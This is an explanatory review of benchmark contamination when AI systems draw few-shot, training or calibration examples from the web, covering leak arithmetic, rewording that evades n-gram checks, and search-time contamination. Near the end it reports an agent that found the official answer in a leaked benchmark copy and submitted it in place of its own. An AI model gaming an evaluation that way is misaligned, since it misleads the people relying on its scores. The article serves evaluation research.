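# Web-retrieved examples as few-shot or calibration data: contamination, sourcing risks and benchmark provenance

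## How AI systems use examples found on the web

A web-retrieved example is a solved task, such as an exam question with its answer or a programming problem with working code, that an AI system or its developer finds online and uses. It may be added to the text that the system reads before it answers, to its training data, or to a small set of cases that developers use to tune its settings. Using such examples is common and often improves results. But the web also contains the questions that researchers use to test AI systems, often with their answers, and a search for examples can return those too.

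A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. A test item is one question or task, with its answer, that the benchmark's makers have reserved for scoring. Benchmarks usually contain other material too, so their makers divide the files into named parts, or splits: a train split for teaching a model, a validation (or development) split for choosing settings, and a test split for the final score. These names are only labels, so anyone who downloads a test split can train on it, and a copy uploaded elsewhere may carry a different label or none.

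Researchers reserve test items so that they can use a system's benchmark score on 1,000 questions to predict how it would do on the next 1,000 of the same kind. That prediction fails if the system has already seen the questions, because a remembered answer earns the same mark as one it worked out. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an item from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. The item asks which fallacy treats a lack of evidence as proof. A model that has read the definition, or the item itself, can simply recall the answer.

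A few-shot example is a solved task placed in the prompt (the text a model receives along with a request) to show the model what to do. A three-shot prompt for translation contains three sentences with their translations, followed by a sentence to translate.

### From a task description to a worked example

*From Intent to Improvement* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticDS, a current system that takes a task description in ordinary language and searches for training data on Hugging Face, a public site where people share datasets and models. The paper's March 2026 snapshot of the site lists 910,119 datasets. A language model turns the user's description into a search plan with several queries, the requirements a dataset must meet, and some preferences. Ordinary code then runs the queries by matching keywords, comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts of similar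 meaning close together), and following links, for example from a model to the datasets behind it. The code discards candidates that openly violate a requirement, and a language model scores the rest on their descriptions and, where available, sample rows. If the results look weak, the system revises its plan and searches again, by default for up to three rounds.

*A Survey on Open Dataset Search in the LLM Era* (2025) calls this kind of retrieval task-oriented search, in which a dataset counts as relevant if it suits the user's task. A drawback is that a good description of the desired training data is also a fair description of the test data. For example, the mathematics query in Chen and colleagues' experiments asks for "advanced competition mathematics instruction-tuning data with difficult problems", and the benchmarks on which they later scored the trained models include sets of competition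 problems.

Other systems retrieve web pages or recordings instead of whole datasets, and a person or program must then extract the usable part. *Watch and Learn* (2025) uses online videos about using computers. For each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, the system retrieves three relevant demonstrations and rewrites each as a sequence of observations, thoughts and actions, in the format the agent already uses. It puts these near the start of the prompt, before the rules.

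A prompt has room for only a few examples, so a system has to select from those it retrieves. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, give the standard formulation. For a question q, a selection rule gives every solved example x in a collection a score s(q, x) and keeps the K examples with the highest scores. The score is commonly the cosine similarity of the embeddings of q and x, which is close to 1 when the texts are close in meaning. Their own method then takes the 20 most similar candidates and uses a second model to estimate how likely each is to help with the question. With eight examples in the prompt, this re-ranking raised average accuracy on five classification datasets by about 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the models involved. *ActICL* (2026) uses an agent to choose the examples. The agent previews candidates, reads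 some in full, and keeps or drops them within a length budget until it commits to a final set. A model then answers the question in a fresh call using that set.

If the collection contains a copy of q, the copy ranks first, because identical texts have a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum. A second stage that selects helpful examples would probably keep it too, since little could help more than the question with its answer attached. Retrieval by similarity therefore favours test items whenever the collection contains them. Song and colleagues work with labelled datasets and keep the questions used to train their selector strictly separate from the test questions, but the open web has no such separation unless someone creates it.

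### Prompt examples, training data and calibration data

An example in a prompt affects only the model's response to that prompt and does not change the model. Anyone who keeps a log of prompts can later see which examples the model was given.

Training, by contrast, alters the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, so the examples influence every later use. The effect can also be large. Chen and colleagues trained three small open models on up to 2,000 rows from each of the five top-ranked datasets, and the models' average score across mathematics, code and medicine rose from 43.5 to 52.8. Gains of this size are why people want to automate the search for datasets.

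Calibration data are examples that set a threshold, a confidence scale or the parameters of a compressed model. They do not teach the task. The word "calibration" covers rather different jobs here, and it is worth keeping them apart:

- **Decision thresholds.** A filter gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to decide at which score it starts blocking. The developers run it on messages they have already labelled and pick the cut-off at which it stops, say, no more than 1% of the harmless ones.
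- **Confidence.** A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Developers compare stated confidence with actual results on labelled examples and rescale where the two diverge.
- **Compression.** Engineers shrink a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, perhaps 4 instead of 16, a step known as quantisation. Rounding does more damage in some places than in others. To find out where, they run sample texts through the model and record how large its internal values become.

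The first two jobs need correct answers and a realistic mix of cases. Compression typically needs only text that resembles what the model will process later, without answers. In each case, a developer who calibrates on test items has fitted a setting to the same items that should be used to test it.

### The route of one exam question

A test item can end up in any of these places without anybody intending to cheat. In an invented example, a technical college puts an old entrance paper and its marking scheme online as a PDF in 2019. One question reads: "A pump empties a 900-litre tank in 45 minutes. At the same rate, how long does it take to empty a tank of 1,500 litres?" The answer is 75 minutes.

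Two years later, a research group gathers 1,000 such questions into a benchmark, assigns the pump question to the test split and uploads everything to a dataset host. The group adds a canary string to the benchmark files, a unique marker that lets others find copies and filter them out, but the college's PDF doesn't contain it.

Then a user of the site merges a dozen mathematics datasets into one file and uploads it under a new name. The merged file has a single split, called "train", and lacks the canary string. A developer downloads the file and has a language model reword each question to get more varied training data. The pump question becomes, "Working steadily, a drain removes 900 litres of water in three quarters of an hour. How many minutes would 1,500 litres need?"

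The answer is still 75, but the longest run of words that the two versions share is "1,500 litres". The usual sign of copying is n-gram overlap, a shared run of n consecutive words or tokens (the word fragments that models process). A search for shared runs of ten words would catch the merged file but miss the reworded one. *Agent2World* (2025) reports a check of this type on a system with a web-searching component. The check found no run of ten tokens shared between everything the component had retrieved and the correct solutions on any of three benchmarks. That is decent evidence against verbatim copying of long passages, but the check would not have caught a reworded problem, such as one with a drain in place of a pump.

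The question can then reach a system in two ways. One model trains on the reworded file and later takes the benchmark. This is training-time contamination, in which the training data includes the test item or text derived from it. Another model has never trained on any version of the question, but during the test it searches the web for similar problems, finds the merged file and copies the pump question and its answer into its prompt as a few-shot example. This is search-time contamination, which comes from pages a system retrieves during testing. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) applies the term to agents that browse the web while answering questions from six medical benchmarks.

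Contamination in general means that test items, or text derived from them, reach a system before or while researchers score it on them. Because the definition depends on timing, there is no contamination if the second model finds the same file while helping a plumber, and the file is a good example to use.

The contamination rate, c, is the share of test items affected. If 80 of the 1,000 questions leak, c is 0.08. The effect on the score depends on how much better the system does on those 80 than it would have without the leak. Decontamination is the removal of test items and their close variants from a pool of examples. In the pump case, that would have been easy at the first upload, but it gets harder with every later step.

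Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, distinguish test data contamination, where a model's pretraining data include test examples and their labels, from task contamination, where those data include the task's training examples. Task contamination involves no leaked test items, but it makes the label "few-shot" false, since the model has seen more than a handful of examples of the task. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen three school-level word problems may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by familiarity. A system designed to gather thousands of training examples from the web is in the latter position, so its score doesn't measure learning from a few examples, even when every test item stays hidden.

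Provenance is a record of where an example came from, who made it, and how it was copied and edited. With that record, anyone could have traced the reworded question about the drain back to a test split. A developer who has only the text sees a question that looks like many harmless problems about tanks. New copies also appear for legitimate reasons. Nwadike and colleagues print several benchmark questions with the answers to explain their argument, and each paper that does this adds another page that a search engine can return.

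A dataset's labels are weak evidence of where its data came from. When a search plan in AgenticDS specifies a train split, the system discards datasets marked as evaluation-only and keeps those with no reported split, ranking them below datasets that clearly qualify. This rule is sensible because many dataset descriptions are incomplete, and a stricter rule would discard good data. But for the pump question, the system would reject the original benchmark if its page were marked evaluation-only, and accept the merged copy as fully compliant because it is labelled "train".

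### Early systems and the sources they blocked

The developers of early web-connected systems already knew about the problem. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only browser. The model sent queries to the Bing search engine, opened pages and quoted passages, then wrote an answer from a prompt containing the question and those quotations. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset built from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The reference answers were the forum's highest-voted replies, so they were publicly available on the web.

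Nakano and colleagues responded by removing all search results and links that led to reddit.com or quora.com, and by showing an error message in place of any page that shared a ten-word run with the question or the reference answer. Using both measures is better than using either alone, because the site list blocks paraphrased answers on the two sites most likely to have them, and the text match blocks verbatim copies on other sites. A blog post that paraphrases a Reddit reply would get past both.

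Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, used web search to help a language model answer questions, without additional training. They sent each question word for word to Google Search, took the text of the top 20 results, split it into six-sentence paragraphs and ranked these by similarity to the question. They put each of the top 50 paragraphs in a separate prompt, after 15 solved examples that showed the model how to draw an answer from evidence. The solved examples came from the question-answering datasets, so only the evidence for the new question came from the live web. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions people had typed into Google, exact matches rose from 25.8% without search to 38.4% with it. The system reached 38.4% by combining several probability scores, with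 weights set on a held-out tenth of the data, which is a small case of calibration.

Searching for a question verbatim is also about the best way to find a page that reprints it. Lazaridou and colleagues made a related point about reproducibility, warning that results might drift over time, partly because newly published documents could provide more direct answers. An open-web test can therefore become easier after its release even if the model doesn't change.

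Systems that retrieve whole datasets followed a year later. *Prompt2Model* (Viswanathan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that takes a user's prompt, searches Hugging Face and shows the 25 closest datasets. The user picks one and identifies the columns that hold inputs and outputs. The system converts the rows to plain text, adds examples written by a larger language model, and trains a small model on the mixture. By default it trains on the train splits of these datasets and evaluates on their test splits, so it relies on the splits being labelled correctly.

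For one experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues wrote a prompt that described SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages, and struck SQuAD itself from the list of datasets that the system could retrieve. The results, as exact matches on SQuAD's test questions, show why the approach caught on:

| Training data | Exact match | Estimated annotation cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 examples from the closest retrieved dataset | 56.8% | about $0 |
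| 3,000 examples written by a language model | 44.2% | about $5 |
| Both together | 61.5% | about $5 |
| 3,000 examples from SQuAD | 61.6% | about $540 |

Data found online and generated data together nearly matched real data at about a hundredth of the price, with the SQuAD benchmark excluded from the pool. Excluding SQuAD was the right step, but the exclusion was by name, so a merged or renamed copy would have stayed in the pool.

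More recent systems fetch worked solutions during a test. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for machine-learning contests that uses a contest's description to search the web for four suitable types of model, with example code for each, and writes a first program around each one. It then keeps the best program and tries to merge in the others. On 22 past contests from the competition site Kaggle, the agent earned a medal in 64% of attempts with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

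The agent's "data leakage checker" guards against a different fault. It reads the part of the program that prepares the data and corrects it if, for example, the program fills gaps in a table with averages that include the test rows. It does not check the pages that the search returned. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying language models may have been trained on public Kaggle discussions of these contests. They had a language model compare the agent's solutions with those discussions, and it rated the solutions sufficiently novel. This is some evidence against copying, whether from training data or from search results, but it does not show how much the agent benefited from what others had written about the same contests. Those discussions were on the open web, so a search tool could in principle also have found them during the run.

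## What leaked examples do to scores and calibration

A short formula gives the effect of a leak on a benchmark score. Suppose that a share c of the items has leaked. Let b be the system's accuracy on those items after the leak, and a the accuracy it would have had on the same items without it. On a benchmark of N items, the system then answers cNb of the leaked items correctly instead of cNa. If its results on the other items stay the same, dividing by N shows that the score has risen by

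c(b − a).

In the pump example, 80 of 1,000 questions leaked. If the system answers 95% of these correctly and would have answered 60% correctly without the leak, its score rises by 0.08 × 35, or 2.8 percentage points. Since b cannot exceed 100%, the rise is never more than c(1 − a). A leak therefore barely raises the score if the questions were easy for the system anyway, but can raise it by almost c if the system would have got nearly all of them wrong.

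Both c and a are hard to determine. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) separates the share of a benchmark that entered training from the share of leaked items in the set that an auditor examines. If 200 of 1,000 items leaked and the auditor examines 100 items, of which 50 leaked, c is 0.2 for the published score and 0.5 for the audit. Observing a, how a system would have done without the leak, requires training a second, clean system. Using the original system's accuracy on items that did not leak can mislead, because easy items are probably shorter, more formulaic and more likely to recur online, as *Excess Separability* (2026) warns. An auditor who compares suspected with unsuspected items may therefore mistake a difference in difficulty for an effect of the leak.

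### Calibrating on leaked questions

The same arithmetic applies when a developer uses web questions to estimate how reliable a system is. Suppose the developer collects 100 questions with answers, and 20 of them have leaked. The system gets 95% of the leaked questions right, which is 19, and 70% of the other 80, which is 56. The developer therefore estimates 75% accuracy, but the system gets only 70% of new questions right. If the developer requires 75% accuracy before letting a system answer without human review, this system wrongly passes.

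Collecting more questions from the same sources does not reduce the bias. With 100 questions, the standard error of the estimate is about 4 points, so a bias of 5 points is hard to tell from noise. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points but the bias is still 5 points, so the developer becomes very confident in a wrong estimate.

Conformal prediction uses calibration data to build a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. In the basic version, the developer scores each of n calibration examples by how badly the system did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer. The developer sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as a threshold. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.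 The guarantee assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning its score is equally likely to land in any position among theirs.

Leaked examples break this assumption because the system does unusually well on them, so their scores tend to be low. With 100 examples, the threshold is the 91st lowest score. If 20 leaked examples all lie below it, the threshold is only the 71st lowest of the 80 clean scores, and the set will contain the right answer to a new question with probability 71/81, or about 88%. With 50 leaked examples, the probability falls to 41/51, or about 80%, while the developer still promises 90%. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, a method for auditing benchmark scores, make the general point that when developers calibrate on one population and apply the result to another, the guarantee holds only up to a mismatch term. Developers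 therefore need to know how large that term can get before the conclusion changes.

### Fine-tuning on leaked items

To measure b − a, researchers leak test items on purpose. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, ran an influential early experiment. They had a language model reword entire test sets until checks for shared runs of words no longer caught the copies, and then trained open models on the result. These are the scores of the 13-billion-parameter models on the original questions:

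| Test set and form of the leak | Before training | After training on the reworded set | After training on the original set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), reworded | 28.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
| MMLU, questions and options reworded | 54.8 | 85.9 | 100 |
| HumanEval (Python programming), rewritten in Python | 36.0 | 81.1 | 100 |
| HumanEval, translated into the language C | 36.0 | 48.2 | 100 |

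On GSM8K, the reworded questions gave about 93% of the gain from the originals. Programs translated into C gave about 19% of the gain from the original programs, so a leak helps less as the copy differs more from the original. These conditions were extreme, since every test item leaked and the MMLU models went through the material 16 times. Yang and colleagues also gave the untrained models five examples in the prompt on MMLU and GSM8K and the trained models none, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable.

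In a more careful version, Opoku and Banahene leaked a random 100 of 200 GSM8K questions into a training set of 1,000 records, then trained four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on it for three passes, with four random seeds each. Fine-tuning also changes accuracy on unleaked questions, often lowering it, so they measured how much more accuracy changed on the leaked ones. On average, the leak added 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 points on unseen rewordings. About three quarters of the gain therefore carried over to new wording, though the interval around that share runs from 50% to 113%. The gain on the leaked wording ranged from 12.5 points for one model to 46 for another. The model with the 46-point gain had lost 34 points on unleaked questions in one of its runs, so much of its apparent gain was accuracy it kept on leaked questions while losing it on others.

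A leak can also lower a score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Opoku and Banahene first leaked questions into a model's training data with the letter of the answer at the end, such as "Answer: A." Their test didn't show the letters and measured only which option's text the model assigned the highest probability. Training mostly taught the model to favour whichever option came first, and accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. When they leaked the text of the correct option instead of its letter, accuracy rose by 49 points relative to the unleaked questions. Copies on the web come in both forms, so the same leaked question could raise the score on one test and lower it on another.

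Comparing leaked and unleaked items also assumes that the leak does not affect scores on the unleaked ones. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) show in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that this assumption can be badly wrong. They trained the open model Olmo 3 on new versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning problems. Accuracy was 66.0% before training. Afterwards it was 85.8% on the leaked half and 86.2% on the other half. An auditor comparing the two halves would find no effect from the leak, even though the overall score rose by 20 points.

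The formula needs a second term to cover such spillover. If accuracy on the unleaked items goes from d to d′, the total change is c(b − a) + (1 − c)(d′ − d). Measuring a and d requires a separate clean training run. Spillover varies a lot in size. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, leaking exact copies of half the items raised accuracy by 16.6 points on those items and by 2.4 points on the rest.

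It is debatable whether spillover is inflation or learning. Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalisation because scores on a related benchmark of detective puzzles stayed flat. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, since Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those puzzles to begin with. Their training examples also contained worked reasoning from a stronger model, which may have taught a useful method for this type of problem. Either way, the score would mislead a user who reads it as a measure of general reasoning.

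The second experiment is closer to what a system does when it gathers a few thousand training rows from the web. It replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with new versions of MuSR items, four for each of 125 items. This matched the rate of such near-copies estimated from Olmo 3's training data. After ten passes, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored about 10 to 11 points higher on the unleaked items than the same models trained without the swap. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without the swap got worse during training.

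Training on a benchmark's official train split appears to affect scores differently from training on leaked test items. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares accuracy on original questions with accuracy on paraphrases of them, using clean models as a reference. According to Opoku and Banahene's summary, the difference was 18.7 points for models trained on leaked test items and close to zero for models trained only on the train split. But this comparison measures an advantage tied to wording, so it would miss most of the spillover that Spiesberger and colleagues found.

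### Repetition and forgetting

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a leaked question is mixed into billions of words of other text, and training continues long after the model has seen it. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained small models from scratch and inserted random groups of benchmark questions at different rates. They removed near-duplicate questions first, so that one question would not leak another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for spending a computing budget efficiently. (The paper's text gives 36 copies where its table has 32.)

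| Model size | Not leaked | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

More copies raised scores more, and the larger model gained more from a few copies. But the effect faded as training went on. When Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions early and then trained the smallest model on a large amount of fresh text, even the questions with 144 copies lost their advantage. Part of the advantage remained when the training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead. In a larger model, OLMo-7B, four copies of four benchmarks raised accuracy by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the small-model experiment and also found strong forgetting,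 but a significant effect remained at 144 copies, which the paper attributes to differences between the groups of questions.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. The models in each pair differed only in that one had test items and other texts inserted into its training data, from 1 to 256 times each. A single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks in the models trained on 100 billion tokens. The effect was weaker in models trained on more text. By the end of training, the models had forgotten items that appeared only in the first quarter, but they retained items that appeared only in the last quarter better than items spread throughout. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) later analysed these models and found that the effect rose at every step from 1 copy to 256.

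The effects of leaked test items can fade during pretraining and return when developers train the model further, as they usually do before release. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items near the start of 25 billion tokens of training. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. After both were trained further on clean examples of the same tasks, the contaminated models again scored higher, mostly by 2 to 4 points. After supervised fine-tuning (training on worked answers), the advantage appeared only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and receives rewards for correct ones, part of the advantage carried over to similar benchmarks that had not leaked. The gaps are small, and the error bars leave out variation between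 training runs, but the models seem to have retained leaked information that the first test could not detect.

Forgetting reduces the effect of leaked examples even less when a system fine-tunes on examples from the web, because those examples are usually among the last things it trains on.

The pretraining experiments gave different results from the fine-tuning ones on reworded leaks. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained models of up to 344 million parameters with as many as 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Scores stayed near the baseline up to about 10 copies and jumped to the ceiling at around 100. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to roughly zero. Similarly, the Hubble models could not answer MMLU questions after training on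 paraphrases of them.

A likely reason is that Yang and colleagues, like Opoku and Banahene, fine-tuned models that could already solve some of the problems, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' models could solve almost none and had only a memorised string to rely on. That kind of memory is also brittle, since adding ordinary randomness to the choice of each word cut the most contaminated models' scores by a factor of up to 40.

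Variety in the training text may also matter. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent events and write news articles, blog posts and other documents about them, so that no model could already have been trained on the facts. Training on the documents raised accuracy on questions about the events, even though the questions were never in the training data. Bare lists of the same facts helped least. Training is supposed to teach models facts from articles, so a rise in accuracy alone does not prove that a question leaked.

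### Correcting a score by spiking

All these experiments leak items in order to study the damage. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers do it routinely in order to repair the score. The method has five steps:

1. Before training, the developer picks some test items at random and inserts them into the training data, each a known number of times. Other items stay out.
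2. After training, the developer measures how familiar each item looks to the model. One such measure, Min-K%++, looks at the words in the item that the model found least likely, with an adjustment for how uncertain the model was at each point. Memorised text contains few surprises.
3. The developer uses the spiked items to fit a simple curve that converts this measure into m, the probability that an item leaked.
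4. A second predictor estimates q, the probability that the model would have answered the item correctly without a leak. It uses another language model's confidence in the right answer as a guide to difficulty.
5. For each item in the actual test, the developer replaces the result y (1 for right, 0 for wrong) with mq + (1 − m)y, and averages these values to get the corrected score.

Suppose the model correctly answers an item that has probably leaked (m = 0.9) and looks hard (q = 0.4). The answer counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 of a correct answer. If the item had almost certainly not leaked, the answer would count as nearly 1. For each item, m corresponds to c in the inflation formula, and q corresponds to a.

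The paired Hubble models offer a way to test this, because the clean model in each pair shows what the score should have been. Wei and colleagues repeatedly drew tests of 500 items in which 30% had leaked. The table gives the typical error on MMLU, in percentage points:

| Method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | 64 or 256 copies, hard items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 29.2 |
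| Give less weight to items that probably leaked (m only) | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 22.3 |
| Replace every result with a prediction (q only) | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 10.5 |
| Combine both, as in step 5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 15.4 |

The first row fits the formula. With c at 0.3, an error of 13.1 points implies that b − a was about 44 points, and an error of 29.2 implies about 97, so nearly every hard item had flipped from wrong to right. Giving less weight to the leaked items doesn't fix the error when hard items leaked, because the remaining items are easier than the full test. The combined method roughly halved that error, to 15 points, but when only easy items leaked, it raised the error from 0.5 points to 11.2. A developer who doesn't know which kind of item leaked therefore can't be sure that the correction will help.

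Fitting the curve in step 3 takes only about 10 spiked items, but the difficulty predictor needs several hundred clean ones. When many copies had leaked, a curve fitted to Wikipedia passages worked nearly as well as one fitted to the benchmark itself, so developers might not have to spike every benchmark. When only one copy had leaked, the familiarity measures barely distinguished leaked items from clean ones, but the leak also distorted the score very little.

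The method has larger limits. The simulation covers only exact copies, and a reworded question may raise accuracy without looking familiar. Wei and colleagues count spillover as legitimate generalisation and leave it in the score, which Spiesberger and colleagues would presumably dispute. Spiking requires access to the training process, and it cannot correct for search-time contamination, which leaves no trace in the model's weights.

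### Examples in the prompt

Prompt examples can change a score substantially without any leak. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in few-shot prompts with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell. The examples seemed to work mainly by showing the model the format, the kind of text to expect and the possible answers. On that evidence, a web page with a few wrong answers would be a tolerable source of examples.

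A page whose answers are all the same may be much worse. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight examples each and asked them to classify short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", as dog or cat. When all eight examples were labeled "cat", the models classified at most 12% of the dog descriptions correctly. With a balanced mix of labels, they managed 51% to 86%. The 12% figure excludes cat descriptions, which are trivially right when every example is labeled "cat", so accuracy on an even mix of both would be around 50%, no better than chance.

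The two findings are compatible, and Liu replicated the earlier one. Eight random labels from two classes almost always include both, since the chance that all eight agree is 1 in 128. Which labels appear seems to matter more than whether they are correct. When Liu replaced the labels with five nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". The shift can also be abrupt. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, still got 42% of the dog items right when seven of the eight examples were labeled "cat", but none when all eight were.

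This is a realistic risk for retrieved examples. A search for messages similar to a suspicious email may return only phishing samples, and selecting examples by similarity makes such one-sided sets more likely. The experiment covers only small models, most of them without the additional training that turns a model into an assistant. In one model with that training, the usual chat format reduced the gap to 18 points. The same collapse may not occur in the best current systems, but checking that a prompt contains more than one label takes almost no effort.

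Developers often try several prompts and keep the best, which can also inflate scores. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that earlier studies had used many extra labelled examples to choose their prompts and settings. The results therefore overstated what a model could do with only a few examples. They then tried two ways of choosing prompts using only the few examples available. Cross-validation holds back each example in turn and checks how well the model predicts it from the others. The second method favours prompts with which the model predicts each label well from the examples before it. Both did only slightly better than picking a prompt at random, and much worse than choosing with extra data.

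If those extra data are the test items, the reported score is also too high. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on 100 test questions. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 77% on average. This 7-point gain involves no memorisation and would vanish on new questions.

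### Text for compressing models

Although calibration for compression needs no answers, the choice of text can substantially affect how well the compressed model does on later tasks. Williams and Aletras (2024) found this when they tested several models and compression methods in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*. (Pruning shrinks a model by removing some of its weights.)

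Testing on the same kind of text can hide this. Engineers commonly judge a compressed model by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), who developed the quantisation method *AWQ*, calibrated on either medical abstracts or company emails and tested on both. Compared with calibrating and testing on the same source, using different sources raised perplexity by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ and by 2.3 to 4.9 with GPTQ, an older method. An engineer who calibrated and tested GPTQ on emails alone would have missed most of that damage, even if no email appeared in both sets. The exchangeability problem can therefore occur without any leaked answers.

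Later work favours calibration text that resembles the model's training data. *Beware of Calibration Data for Pruning Large Language Models* (Ji, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that such text gave better results, and that at high levels of pruning the choice of text could matter more than the choice of an advanced pruning method. Most developers do not publish their training data, so *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2025) describes having the model generate its own calibration text. This often worked better than real text, and it avoids a web search that might return test items.

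## Search logs: research agents that find test questions and answers

A search log records the queries an agent sent and the pages it received, so auditors can use it to find leaks through web search. If one of those pages contains the test question and its answer, the agent had access to the answer. Auditors can't tell from the log whether the agent would have answered correctly anyway, so researchers have to estimate that separately.

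Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, introduced the term search-time contamination for this kind of leak. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, tested three agents from Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. The last is a deep research agent, meaning that it runs many searches in a row and reads the results before it answers. In May and June 2025, the researchers gave the agents three benchmarks:

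- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), 2,500 expert-written questions from more than a hundred fields
- SimpleQA, 4,326 short factual questions
- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which each agent answered four times to reduce noise

Researchers commonly use all three to compare models that have no web access. Han and colleagues kept the prompts from those offline tests and let the agents search.

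### Copies on Hugging Face

To find leaks, a short program checked the URLs of the pages the agent retrieved for each question. It flagged a question if any URL contained both "huggingface" and a form of the benchmark's name. The table shows how many questions it flagged, excluding those for which the agent's service failed to respond.

| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
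|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 84 of 2,500 (3.36%) | 86 of 2,497 (3.44%) | 80 of 2,379 (3.36%) |
| SimpleQA | 52 of 4,326 (1.20%) | 48 of 4,326 (1.11%) | 43 of 4,326 (0.99%) |
| GPQA, four runs | 42 of 1,792 (2.34%) | 34 of 1,792 (1.90%) | 74 of 1,781 (4.15%) |

The paper's abstract gives a rate of about 3% for the three benchmarks together, but on SimpleQA it was closer to 1%.

These counts can be too high or too low because the program checks only a page's address, not its content. For HLE it searches for the letters "hle", so it would count a Hugging Face dataset with "athlete" in its address as a leak. Even a page that does hold the benchmark may not show the question the agent is working on. The program also misses every copy on another site or under a different name. As printed, it is case-sensitive, so it would miss an address containing "SimpleQA" unless someone had converted the addresses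 to lower case first.

The agents' written reasoning confirms that at least some of the leaks were real. In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out a wrong answer, then found the official one in a copy of HLE and submitted that instead. The official HLE and GPQA datasets required an access request, but other users had downloaded the files and uploaded them again without that restriction, in some cases after removing the canary string.

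Han and colleagues also tested search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspect that those companies' retrieval tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The 3.4% rate is therefore specific to Perplexity's agents in mid-2025. A rerun today might also give a lower rate, because the researchers asked for several of the copies they had found to be removed or restricted.

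### Why leaked and unleaked questions are hard to compare

On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on the flagged questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research's was 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every flagged question correctly, about 7 points better than on the rest, but there were too few flagged questions for the difference to be statistically significant. For Sonar Deep Research, the difference was 1.3 points. On GPQA, the agents did no better on the flagged questions, and if anything slightly worse.

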